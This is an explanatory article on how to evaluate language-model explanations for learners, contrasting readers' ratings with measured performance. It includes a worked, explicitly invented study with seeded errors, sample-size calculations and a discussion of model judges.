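Fixing a bug is closer to what programmers want explanations for. But it also depends on skill at editing and testing, and some people succeed by trial and error. Results therefore vary a lot between people who read the same text, so a study needs more participants to detect the effect of the explanation.

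These three tasks measure how much an explanation helps readers while they can still see it, so finding out what they learned requires testing them without it. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 practised programming, some of them with an AI code generator. The generator improved its users' work during practice, but the groups' overall correctness did not differ significantly in tests without it, either immediately afterwards or a week later.

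### Better ratings, similar repairs

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) collected ratings and repairs from the same people. They recruited 103 participants online and gave each one of four short Python programs with a single bug. One program, for example, called `maximum` instead of Python's `max`. Participants saw either Python's standard error message or one of two versions written by a language model. The short version gave the cause and a hint for fixing it in about 25 words, and the longer one had three to five supportive sentences.

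Participants had three attempts, and a repair counted only if the program passed hidden tests. Afterwards they rated the message. They found the short version's vocabulary and sentences easier than the standard message's and said it took less mental effort. They also found both rewritten versions less authoritarian in tone, but repairs improved less clearly than these ratings did.

| Repaired the program | Standard message | Short version | Longer version |
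|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 46% (6 of 13) | 54% (7 of 13) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| Experts | 68% (15 of 22) | 82% (18 of 22) | 90% (19 of 21) |
| Everyone | 60% (21 of 35) | 71% (25 of 35) | 73% (24 of 33) |

Moraru and colleagues sorted people into novices and experts with an eight-question test, and used years of Python experience to place those with middling scores. They found no statistically significant improvement in repairs and concluded that explanations which feel better don't necessarily make people better at debugging. Participants rated the messages after trying to repair the program, so some may have rated a message more favorably because they had just succeeded.

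### "Not significant" and "no effect"

A result is not significant if chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference of that size. That doesn't show that the true difference is zero. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people is roughly

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Among the experts, 90% repaired the program with the longer version and 68% with the standard message. The difference is 22 percentage points with a margin of error of 23, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of one point to a gain of 45. For novices with the short version, the range is from 31 points worse to 46 points better. The formula for these ranges is only approximate for groups this small, but a more exact one would still give ranges too wide to be useful.

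Suppose better messages raised the share of successful repairs from 60% to 70%, a worthwhile gain in any programming course. A study with 35 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. To find it four times in five, the study would need roughly 350 people per group. With 35, it could reliably have detected only a very large benefit, such as a rise from 60% to 88%.

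Showing that a new message makes no useful difference takes a different test. Researchers decide how large a difference would still be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points either way, and then check whether the whole range of plausible values for the difference lies within those limits. If the true difference were zero and about 60% of people repaired the program, a study would need around 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

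The same mistake can make a benefit seem to disappear. In the essay experiment by Meyer and colleagues, model-written feedback improved the revised essays by 0.19 standard deviations, a significant difference. Chen and colleagues report that the difference on a new essay written afterwards was 0.13 standard deviations and not significant. This doesn't show that the students learned nothing lasting, because the study was too small to establish that the benefit had shrunk at all.

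Repair rates also varied between the four programs. For one, Python's standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten messages identified the right one. Three of nine people repaired that program with the standard message and 11 of 17 with a rewritten one. For the other three programs together, the rates were 69% and 75%. The samples were small, but new information about the cause seems to have helped more than easier wording. A questionnaire about vocabulary and tone would not show that difference.

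All the rewritten messages came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own hardware. Current models are far more capable, so the study provides little evidence of how much the best available explanations would help. Moraru and colleagues cite a much larger randomised study by Wang, Mitchell and Piech, in which error messages written by a GPT model reduced repeated errors and additional attempts in a real Python course.

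### Better answers, similar ratings

A larger experiment found a difference in students' performance that was largely absent from their ratings. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Denny and colleagues gave 971 first-year engineering students two short C programs, each with three explanations by GPT-4o. The explanations were either varied (one each about the function, the concept and the goal) or similar (three responses to the same request). The first program added up an array using recursion, with a function that calls itself on a smaller part of the array.

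After each program, students answered one multiple-choice and one open question. The multiple-choice questions were too easy to be informative, since about 90% of students got them right with either kind of explanation. For one program, the published counts and percentages contradict each other about which group did better. The open questions were harder, and in one, students had to compare the recursive function with a loop.

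| Correct open answers | Varied explanations | Similar explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sumArray` | 47.9% | 40.2% | 7.7 points |
| `randomizeString` | 65.8% | 57.7% | 8.1 points |
| `countChar` | 70.1% | 62.4% | 7.7 points |

The abstract reports the higher accuracy but doesn't mention that the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which tripled the p-value from about 0.03 to 0.095.

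The correction is probably too cautious, because the three differences are almost equal and all favour varied explanations. Combining them from the published counts gives a difference of 7.8 points, with a 95% range of about 3 to 13. This treats the programs as separate experiments, which is reasonable because the kind of explanation students saw for the second program didn't depend on the kind they saw for the first. About a fifth of the students gave no open answers that were complete enough, but the share was nearly the same for both kinds of explanation. Varied explanations probably helped, although a new study with the combined test planned in advance would be more convincing.

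Students rated helpfulness only once, after both programs. Those who had seen varied explanations both times gave an average of 3.68 out of 5, and those who had seen similar ones both times gave 3.55. Averages for students who had seen one of each were between these two or slightly below both, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.73). If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error for the gap of 0.13 is around 0.2, so the ratings are compatible with either a slight preference for varied explanations or no preference.

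The ratings that Bernstein and colleagues collected were too coarse to show that the varied explanations helped students, but they didn't show that students disliked those explanations. Most students had no way of knowing how well they would have understood the program with other explanations. A study that collected only ratings would have given teachers no reason to choose the varied explanations.

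### Two experiments outside programming

Model judges can also miss what helps people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people an active learning strategy, in which they choose the most informative test. They had to find a faulty connection in an electrical circuit, where the best first test rules out about half of the possible locations whatever the result.

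Several language models wrote the explanations together, and three models scored them. These explanations scored higher than those from a single model and, for two earlier teaching tasks, higher than templates that experts had written. Human experts then checked the top-scoring explanations and chose which to use in the experiment.

The researchers analysed the results of 144 people. Forty learned only by practising with feedback, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead of the models'. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits and for two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

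The groups had only 40 and 62 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a benefit of more than half a standard deviation, and there could have been a smaller one. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits but the models' did not. Ai and colleagues suggest that the models' explanations were too long for the task. Their judges had scored explanations on depth and level of detail, which tend to favour longer texts.

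Students in the web development course that Mihaylova and colleagues studied also did worse after longer feedback. Their next submissions were less often correct, and they needed more attempts. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that length caused the worse results, and a model may write more when a program has more problems. The finding is still a reason for caution about the Auckland students' preference for detailed explanations.

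Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, measured students' confidence as well as their accuracy. At a Chinese high school, 44 students answered 20 multiple-choice questions about four unfamiliar concepts in physics and biology. All had the textbook explanations, and half also had analogies written by GPT-4o. The analogies significantly raised confidence in both subjects, but they significantly raised accuracy only in biology (p = 0.042).

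One of the biology analogies also shows how an explanation can be correct and still mislead. It compared the immune response to something familiar but left out which cells recognise an invader. On a question about this, students given the analogy did 27 percentage points worse than those given only the textbook. Two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. The students rated their own answers, not the analogies, but readers who feel sure they understood an explanation are likely to rate it highly.

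### When liking and learning rise together

In other studies, people performed better with the version that got higher ratings. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), students read a chapter either in an ordinary digital reader or in Learn Your Way, which uses Google's Gemini models to present the material in several forms. Students who used Learn Your Way scored higher on an immediate test and a later retention test (p = 0.03 for each), and they rated the experience more highly. *The Right Kind of Help* (Ghosh and Gotovos, 2025) compared three kinds of programming feedback with no feedback among 398 pupils in grades 4 to 7. Pupils who received feedback did better while they had it, did no worse on later tasks without it, and reported more engagement and a greater sense of progress.

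Hints for programs show a similar pattern. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) analysed 6,693 submissions by 215 students. In a quality check, 92.5% of the hints written in ordinary language were helpful, and students who received such hints completed more exercises. Only 66% of the generated test cases were valid, and their overall effect was weak.

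These results make it unlikely that ratings and performance are generally unrelated. But each study compares only a few versions, and with just two, ratings and test scores would agree on the better one half the time by chance. Ratings may also reflect something other than the explanations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that students who thought the AI aids had improved their experience also gave the course higher marks, averaging 4.18 for "I learned a lot in this course", compared with 3.35 among those who thought the aids had made it worse. Students' opinions of the aids may have influenced their opinions of the course, or the reverse.

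*Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024) provides the best evidence from programming that students can learn from hints they like. Beginners in a C# course received GPT-4's hints about errors that stopped their programs from running, but only for the first half of each set of exercises. Of the 25 students who rated the hints, 56% generally found them very or extremely useful. Results were mixed while the hints were available, but after the hints were removed, the students who had received them made fewer errors than the control group for five of the six most common error types. The exception was errors in converting between data types, which take more understanding than a missing semicolon. The comparison is descriptive and covers few students, but researchers would have missed the apparent benefit if they had ended the study when the hints stopped.

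Ratings might also matter because people have to read an explanation before it can help them. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors. Offering them feedback from GPT-3.5 did not significantly improve their test scores. Those who received it scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than the rest, but they had chosen to ask for it and may already have been keener. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a significant benefit in two of seven lessons.

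In 94% of the 332 ratings, people said the feedback was helpful. Such ratings could predict use if people return to explanations they like, and use could lead to learning. Thomas and colleagues didn't test whether people return, and only people who had received feedback could rate it. It is plausible that they do, though, since some students stayed away from CodeAid after bad experiences. Even an explanation that does well in a laboratory, where people have to read it, won't teach anything elsewhere if nobody wants to read it.

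### When a rating can stand in for performance

A rating is enough to support a claim about the experience itself, such as that students found an explanation pleasant to read. A claim that one explanation helps people more than another needs a performance measure, unless earlier work with similar readers, code and explanations has shown that higher-rated explanations lead to better performance. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) recommends using ratings to complement performance measures. In one of its experiments, people clearly preferred one of two styles of explanation and trusted it more, but were about equally accurate with both.

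Researchers can test whether ratings track performance by collecting both in one study and correlating them. Shao and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.2 between students' confidence and their accuracy within each group and concept, so the more confident students were hardly more often right. These correlations don't measure whether the analogies that inspired more confidence also taught more, which is what someone choosing between explanations needs to know.

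The two can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| | Average rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed account, stronger students | 4.5 | 50% |
| Flawed account, weaker students | 4.0 | 20% |
| Line-by-line account, stronger students | 4.0 | 90% |
| Line-by-line account, weaker students | 3.5 | 60% |

For each explanation, the students who gave higher ratings also made better predictions, because stronger students find everything easier. Yet the explanation with the higher average rating led to far worse predictions. Researchers should therefore average the ratings and the performance for each explanation before correlating them.

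Testing whether ratings match how well readers do on a task requires many explanations, including some that are fluent but wrong, since ratings and performance are most likely to differ on those. Several readers must see each explanation, and researchers should assign explanations to readers at random. Ideally, readers give their ratings before the task, so that success or failure can't influence them. If the programs differ, researchers also need to compare explanations within each program, because an easy program can raise both ratings and task scores.

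The correlation translates into how often a choice based on ratings would be right. If both measures roughly follow a normal curve, the higher-rated of two explanations is also the more effective one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.2 this is 56%, little better than tossing a coin. For 0.6 it is 70%, and for 0.9 it is 86%. A study of 20 explanations that finds a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.8, so choosing by ratings could be right anywhere from 56% to 80% of the time. That might do for deciding which of several drafts to test first, but not for telling teachers which explanation their students will learn more from.

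## A complete study worked through with numbers

In this invented study, researchers test whether a language model's explanations help first-year students understand short functions, and whether the students notice when an explanation is wrong. They compare two prompts for the same model. One asks for a paragraph, and the other asks for a sentence on the function's purpose, then a numbered list explaining each line.

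### The design

The raters are 240 students in the sixth week of a C course, because they are the intended readers. The code consists of 24 functions of five to ten lines, all renamed `foo`. Each student works through ten different functions in random order. Two have no explanation, three have a correct paragraph, three have a correct line-by-line account, one has a flawed paragraph, and one has a flawed line-by-line account. The students know that a model wrote the explanations, as they would in the course. The same model wrote both kinds, so the study doesn't need to hide the source.

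Students first rate how useful the explanation is for understanding the function, from 1 to 5. Then they predict the output for one input with the explanation still on the screen. Finally they choose between "correct", "contains a mistake" and "I can't tell". Because they face that last choice eight times, they will be more watchful than usual.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their main comparison (how often students detect errors in each kind of explanation), their rules for excluding participants and the date they will stop. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) recommends this because many small choices in an analysis can together make almost any finding look significant. It also notes that removing people who fail attention checks can bias the sample, so the researchers keep everyone who finishes.

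### Why the researchers write their own errors

If 2% of a model's explanations contain an error, a sample of 50 will include one flawed explanation on average and has a 36% chance of including none (0.98⁵⁰). That rate is realistic for current models on simple material, judging by the few flaws reviewers found in GPT-5.4's explanations. Researchers would have to check about 1,200 paragraphs at that rate to collect 24 flawed ones. Codex got a third of its lines wrong, so a handful of its explanations would have supplied enough errors.

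Researchers who study automatic marking have the same problem. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations*, Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky (2026) used 1,854 pairs of student and expert explanations of single lines of code. Annotators had marked the student's explanation as incorrect in only 60 pairs. To get more incorrect explanations, the researchers had a small OpenAI model write three for each line, and two annotators checked a sample of 100. Checking a sample may be enough for a large test set, but if ten students will judge each flawed text, every text needs to be checked.

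### One changed word

The easiest way to match a wrong version to the right one in length and tone is to write the right one first, with the change already in mind. For the largest-value function, the correct paragraph could read:

"This function finds the largest value in an array. It stores the first element, then compares each later element with the stored value. Whenever an element is greater, it replaces the stored value. After checking the last element, the function returns the stored value."

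Changing a single word produces any of the three kinds of error in the study.

| Kind of error | Correct word | Wrong word | What a misled reader believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparison | greater | smaller | The function keeps the smallest element |
| Wrong loop bound | after | before | The function ignores the last element |
| Invented purpose | largest | commonest | The function finds the most frequent value |

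The output question needs an input that reveals each of the three errors. Given 3, 8 and 5, a reader who thinks the loop stops early would still correctly answer 8. Given 3, 3 and 8, the function returns 8, but a reader misled by any of these errors would answer 3. All students can therefore answer the same question about a function, whichever version they saw.

Each of the 24 functions gets one of three kinds of error, with eight functions per kind. The same error appears in the flawed versions of the function's paragraph and its line-by-line account. Both explanations also have a correct version, which makes 96 texts. Two programmers compare every text with the code and confirm that the correct versions contain no false statements and the flawed versions contain only the intended error.

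Some of these errors, such as "smaller" after "largest", contradict the rest of the text, so they are easier to find. In half of the functions with a reversed comparison, the researchers also change the stated purpose to match. They show both versions of each text to ten colleagues who can't see the code, and ask which is wrong. If nearly all of them answer correctly, students could also find the error without reading the code, so the researchers report results for those texts separately.

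Reversed comparisons and misunderstood loops are errors that Codex really made. The rare errors of current models may be subtler, such as a wrong statement about an empty array, and harder for students to notice. If the researchers find genuine errors while preparing the texts, they should keep them as extra material.

Giving each student two flawed explanations out of eight is a compromise. If half were wrong, students would soon distrust them all, and if only one in 50 were wrong, each student would have to read 50 to see one error. Two in eight is still far above the natural rate, so the researchers also check whether students detect more errors late in the session than early on. If they do, they have probably learned to expect errors.

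### Correcting the students afterwards

The consent form warns students that some explanations may contain mistakes but doesn't give a number. Teachers can't leave first-year students believing that a loop skips the last element, so after the tenth function each student sees the two flawed explanations again, with the wrong word marked, the right word beside it, and the code's output for the test input. A general notice that "some explanations were false" would leave students to guess which ones, and might make them doubt the correct ones.

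The students then answer both output questions again. Anyone who still gets one wrong can go through the function with a tutor. Students who leave early receive the corrections by email, and the teacher discusses the three kinds of error in the next class, before any graded test.

### When 400 ratings are worth 37

Suppose 100 students each rate the same four paragraphs. That gives 400 ratings, but if one paragraph is clumsy, 100 of those ratings are low for the same reason. The ratings are good evidence about these four paragraphs but much weaker evidence about the paragraphs the model usually writes.

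The intraclass correlation measures how strongly ratings of the same text resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts, so it is 0 if the texts don't differ and 1 if everyone who rates a text gives it the same score. With m ratings per text, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The effective number of ratings is the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative about the average text. It equals the actual number of ratings divided by the design effect. For m = 100 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the effective number for the 400 ratings is 400 / 10.9 ≈ 37.

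| Texts | Ratings per text | Design effect | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10.9 | 37 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 138 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.9 | 211 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 |

Recruiting more students for the same four texts hardly helps. The effective number of students can't exceed 40, which is the number of texts divided by the intraclass correlation.

In the Auckland study, GPT-3 and the students each received roughly 1,900 ratings, but for only 27 texts each, or about 70 ratings per text. At an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each set is equivalent to about 240 independent ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference between the two sources would be 0.18, and GPT-3's lead of 0.22 in accuracy would be barely significant. At an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the margin would be 0.25, and only GPT-3's lead of 0.37 in ease would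 still be significant.

Advice on sample size is usually about the number of participants. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 for most designs, and add that fewer will do if each participant makes several judgments. But having enough participants doesn't make up for having too few texts. Moraru and colleagues had 103 participants but only four programs, so a fifth program with an unusually misleading error message might have changed their result.

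In the invented study, ten students judge each flawed text, which gives 240 judgments for each kind of explanation. At an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 240 judgments are equivalent to about 126 independent ones. If students detect about 35% of the errors in one kind of explanation, the detection rate for the other kind must be about 17 percentage points higher for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the same 240 judgments covered only four functions, the difference would have to be about 33 points.

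The figure of 0.1 is a guess, which a pilot with a few dozen students can replace with a rough estimate. If the true figure is 0.2, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more, and adding functions would help more than adding students.

### Separate effects for students and texts

The ratings are grouped both by text and by student, since each text has several raters and each student rates several texts. The design effect accounts for only one of these groupings. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend analysing such data with mixed-effects models, as psycholinguists do.

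A model of this kind treats each rating as the overall average plus adjustments for the kind of explanation, how generous the student is, and how highly explanations of that function tend to be rated. It treats whatever remains as chance. If a student gives everything a 5, the model attributes the high ratings to the student rather than to the explanations. If a function is so easy that any explanation of it seems clear, the model attributes the high ratings to the function.

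The model can also let the difference between the two kinds of explanation vary from function to function. A line-by-line explanation may help a lot with nested loops but be tedious for a five-line function. The more this difference varies, the wider the margin of error, because a different set of 24 functions could easily have given a different result. For yes-or-no results, such as whether a student detected an error, the same approach works with odds instead of ratings.

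### The better-rated explanation does worse

The students have now finished, and these are the invented counts.

| | Code alone | Paragraph | Line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | – | 24, 72, 192, 384, 288 | 48, 144, 288, 336, 144 |
| Flawed explanations called mistaken | – | 60 of 240 | 120 of 240 |
| Correct explanations called mistaken | – | 72 of 720 | 90 of 720 |
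| Right outputs without an explanation | 264 of 480 | – | – |
| Right outputs with a correct explanation | – | 504 of 720 | 540 of 720 |
| Right outputs with a flawed explanation | – | 84 of 240 | 132 of 240 |

The mean rating of the paragraphs is

(24 × 1 + 72 × 2 + 192 × 3 + 384 × 4 + 288 × 5) / 960 = 3.9

and the same calculation gives 3.4 for the line-by-line accounts. The detection rate is the share of flawed explanations that students called mistaken, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones. The comprehension score is the share of outputs that students predicted correctly. The margins of error below use the design effect with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. They are rough and probably too wide, because the same students and functions appear in both columns.

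| | Paragraph | Line by line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 50% | 25 ± 12 points |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 ± 6 points |
| Comprehension, correct explanation | 70% | 75% | 5 ± 9 points |
| Comprehension, flawed explanation | 35% | 55% | 20 ± 12 points |

Students rated the paragraphs half a point higher than the line-by-line explanations but noticed only half as many of the errors in them. Readers of the line-by-line explanations marked few additional correct statements as wrong, so suspicion alone doesn't explain why they found more errors. The numbered lines probably made it easier to compare each statement with the code.

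The ratings barely show this. Paragraph explanations average 3.9 when correct and 3.8 when flawed, while line-by-line explanations average 3.5 and 3.1. Researchers who collected only ratings would have recommended the paragraphs.

Without an explanation, students predict 55% of the outputs correctly. A correct one-paragraph explanation raises this to 70%, and a flawed one lowers it to 35%. If 2% of the paragraphs are flawed, the average is 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 35 = 69%, about 14 points higher than with no explanation. The paragraphs would stop helping on average only if more than about 43% were flawed. Students given a flawed line-by-line account score 55%, the same as with no explanation.

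The rates can also be used to estimate how well a button for reporting mistakes would work. Of 1,000 paragraphs, 20 would be flawed, and students would report five of them. They would also report 98 of the 980 correct ones. Only about one report in 20 would be justified, and 15 flawed paragraphs would go unreported.

The study doesn't show whether correct line-by-line explanations teach readers more than other correct explanations, because the difference in comprehension is smaller than its margin of error. It also doesn't show which of the three kinds of error is hardest to notice. Each kind has only 80 judgments per kind of explanation, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 20 points.

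### What a reader needs in order to judge the study

Checking or repeating the study requires details that papers often leave out. Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed papers on generated text from two conferences in 2018. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) examines 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 to find human evaluations to repeat. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) covers 39 papers on automatic summarisation that included human evaluations.

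| Detail | In the invented study | How often it was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 240 | 59 of 116 papers (Belz and colleagues) |
| Type of rater | First-year students in a C course | 37 of 116 papers (Belz and colleagues) |
| Number of judgments | Ten functions per student, with the number of students for each version | 15 of 116 papers (Belz and colleagues) |
| Order and assignment of texts | Random order, each function once per student | 87.5% of papers (van der Lee and colleagues) |
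| Agreement between raters | Share of students who called each text mistaken | 27 of 39 papers (*Revisiting the Gold Standard*) |
| Calculation behind the sample size | Design effect and smallest detectable difference | 39 of 39 papers (*Revisiting the Gold Standard*) |

The researchers should also publish the exact questions and answer options, which *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* treats as the minimum for documenting how a study was set up. Because this study uses seeded errors, they should publish the 96 texts as well. Readers can't interpret a detection rate of 25% without seeing how obvious the errors were. Publishing the individual answers, without names, would let others fit a different model.

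Writing to authors later often fails to recover missing information. Belz and colleagues contacted authors about all 116 papers and got replies for 39%. Only 20 authors supplied enough information to continue. The information was often unavailable because the person who had run the experiment, usually a graduate student, had moved on and nobody had kept the files. Of the six experiments the team chose to repeat, five had flaws or errors.

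In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) called for standard evaluation sheets. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is one such sheet, with mostly multiple-choice questions about a single experiment. Filling it in before collecting data is a good way to find details that are still undecided. The guide *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* gives advice for each stage of a study, from planning to running to publishing. General checklists from institutions are less thorough. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) grouped the criticisms in 257 papers into 22 concerns and found that many don't appear in such checklists.

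### What happens when others repeat a study

Full documentation makes it possible to repeat a study, but the result may still differ. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report on eight repeats by other laboratories, which had detailed information from the original researchers. In one experiment, which resembles a check of explanations for errors, two people read definitions of scientific terms from three systems and said whether each definition contained an error, using the internet to help them.

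| Definitions in which both raters found an error | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 16% | 33% | 67% |
| Repeat | 57% | 51% | 54% |

The original study found large differences between the systems, but the repeat found almost none. No other experiment that year reproduced so badly. By contrast, when raters only had to choose which of two texts was closer in meaning to a third, two repeats with 120 people each gave nearly the same scores as the original study.

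In three years of repeated experiments, those with more raters tended to reproduce better. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 reproduced well or moderately well. In the other one, more than 130 people counted how many statements in a text contradicted the data, and the counts still differed widely. Adding raters evidently doesn't make up for a judgment that is too hard.

Students in the invented study make a similarly hard judgment, but the researchers know the right answer for every text. The study measures the students' mistakes, so those mistakes don't make its classification of the texts unreliable. A repeat at another university could still give a different detection rate if its students read code better or worse.

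### A language model as an extra rater

A language model can't report whether a first-year student found an explanation useful, so it can't replace any of the 240 students. It could help with work that experts would otherwise do, such as checking the 96 texts for unintended errors. Before relying on it, researchers need to compare its judgments with human judgments of the same kind of text.

The natural standard for a model's agreement with human raters is how well the humans agree with one another. Chen and colleagues had three trained researchers and OpenAI's o1 score feedback on students' code explanations. For total scores, kappa was 0.55 to 0.58 between researchers but only 0.31 to 0.41 between researchers and o1. For whether the feedback identified a real problem in the student's answer, it was 0.44 to 0.46 between researchers and 0.14 to 0.28 with o1. The model was given the same written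 criteria but no practice rounds, so worked examples in the prompt might have helped.

That standard is useful only if the people agree reasonably well with each other. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Scarlatos and colleagues in which two annotators' scores for tutoring messages correlated at 0.15 with each other and at 0.27 with the model's scores. The higher correlation with the model is only weak evidence that its scores were right.

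Overall accuracy can be even more misleading when errors are rare. Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge student explanations using three prompts that each defined a correct explanation differently. Their published counts add up to these totals.

| Definition of "correct" in the prompt | Accuracy | Incorrect explanations caught | Correct explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1 of 60 | 22 of 1,794 |
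| Describes the result of running the line | 96% | 14 of 60 | 20 of 1,794 |
| Describes the line's role in the program | 80% | 31 of 60 | 337 of 1,794 |

A judge that called every explanation correct would have been 97% accurate. With the first prompt, the model called almost every explanation correct, and it caught the most errors with the least accurate prompt. Older methods, which judged explanations by their similarity to an expert's, reached at most 65%, but according to the published counts, half the explanations in their test set were wrong. The accuracies therefore aren't comparable, although Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues conclude from them that the model outperformed the older methods.

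Current models may do much better than GPT-3.5 and o1, but each new judge needs its own test. The researchers can use the seeded errors for this, since they already know which of the 96 texts are flawed. Suppose a model flags 46 of the 48 flawed texts and one of the 48 correct ones. Its detection rate is 96%, with a 95% range of about 86% to 99%. The researchers could then use it to screen more explanations of similar functions, while people check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

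A model judge may find errors planted by people more easily than errors made by a model, because it may misread the code in the same way as the model that wrote the explanation. The test should include some errors made by models. A judge from a different developer may reduce both this risk and the favouritism that o1 showed towards its own feedback, but Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that such favouritism can persist across models.

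The ReproNLP organisers use models to help interpret studies that contradict each other. For the scientific definitions, two models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' texts, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is closer to the truth, but they don't conclude that the repeat study was done carelessly. In another case, the models' scores fell between those of the two human studies and didn't resolve the disagreement.

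This can work for questions with a right answer, such as whether a definition is true, but not for the students' ratings or detection rates. If students at one university notice 25% of the errors and students at another notice 45%, both figures may be correct, and a model that finds all the errors can't show which is more typical.
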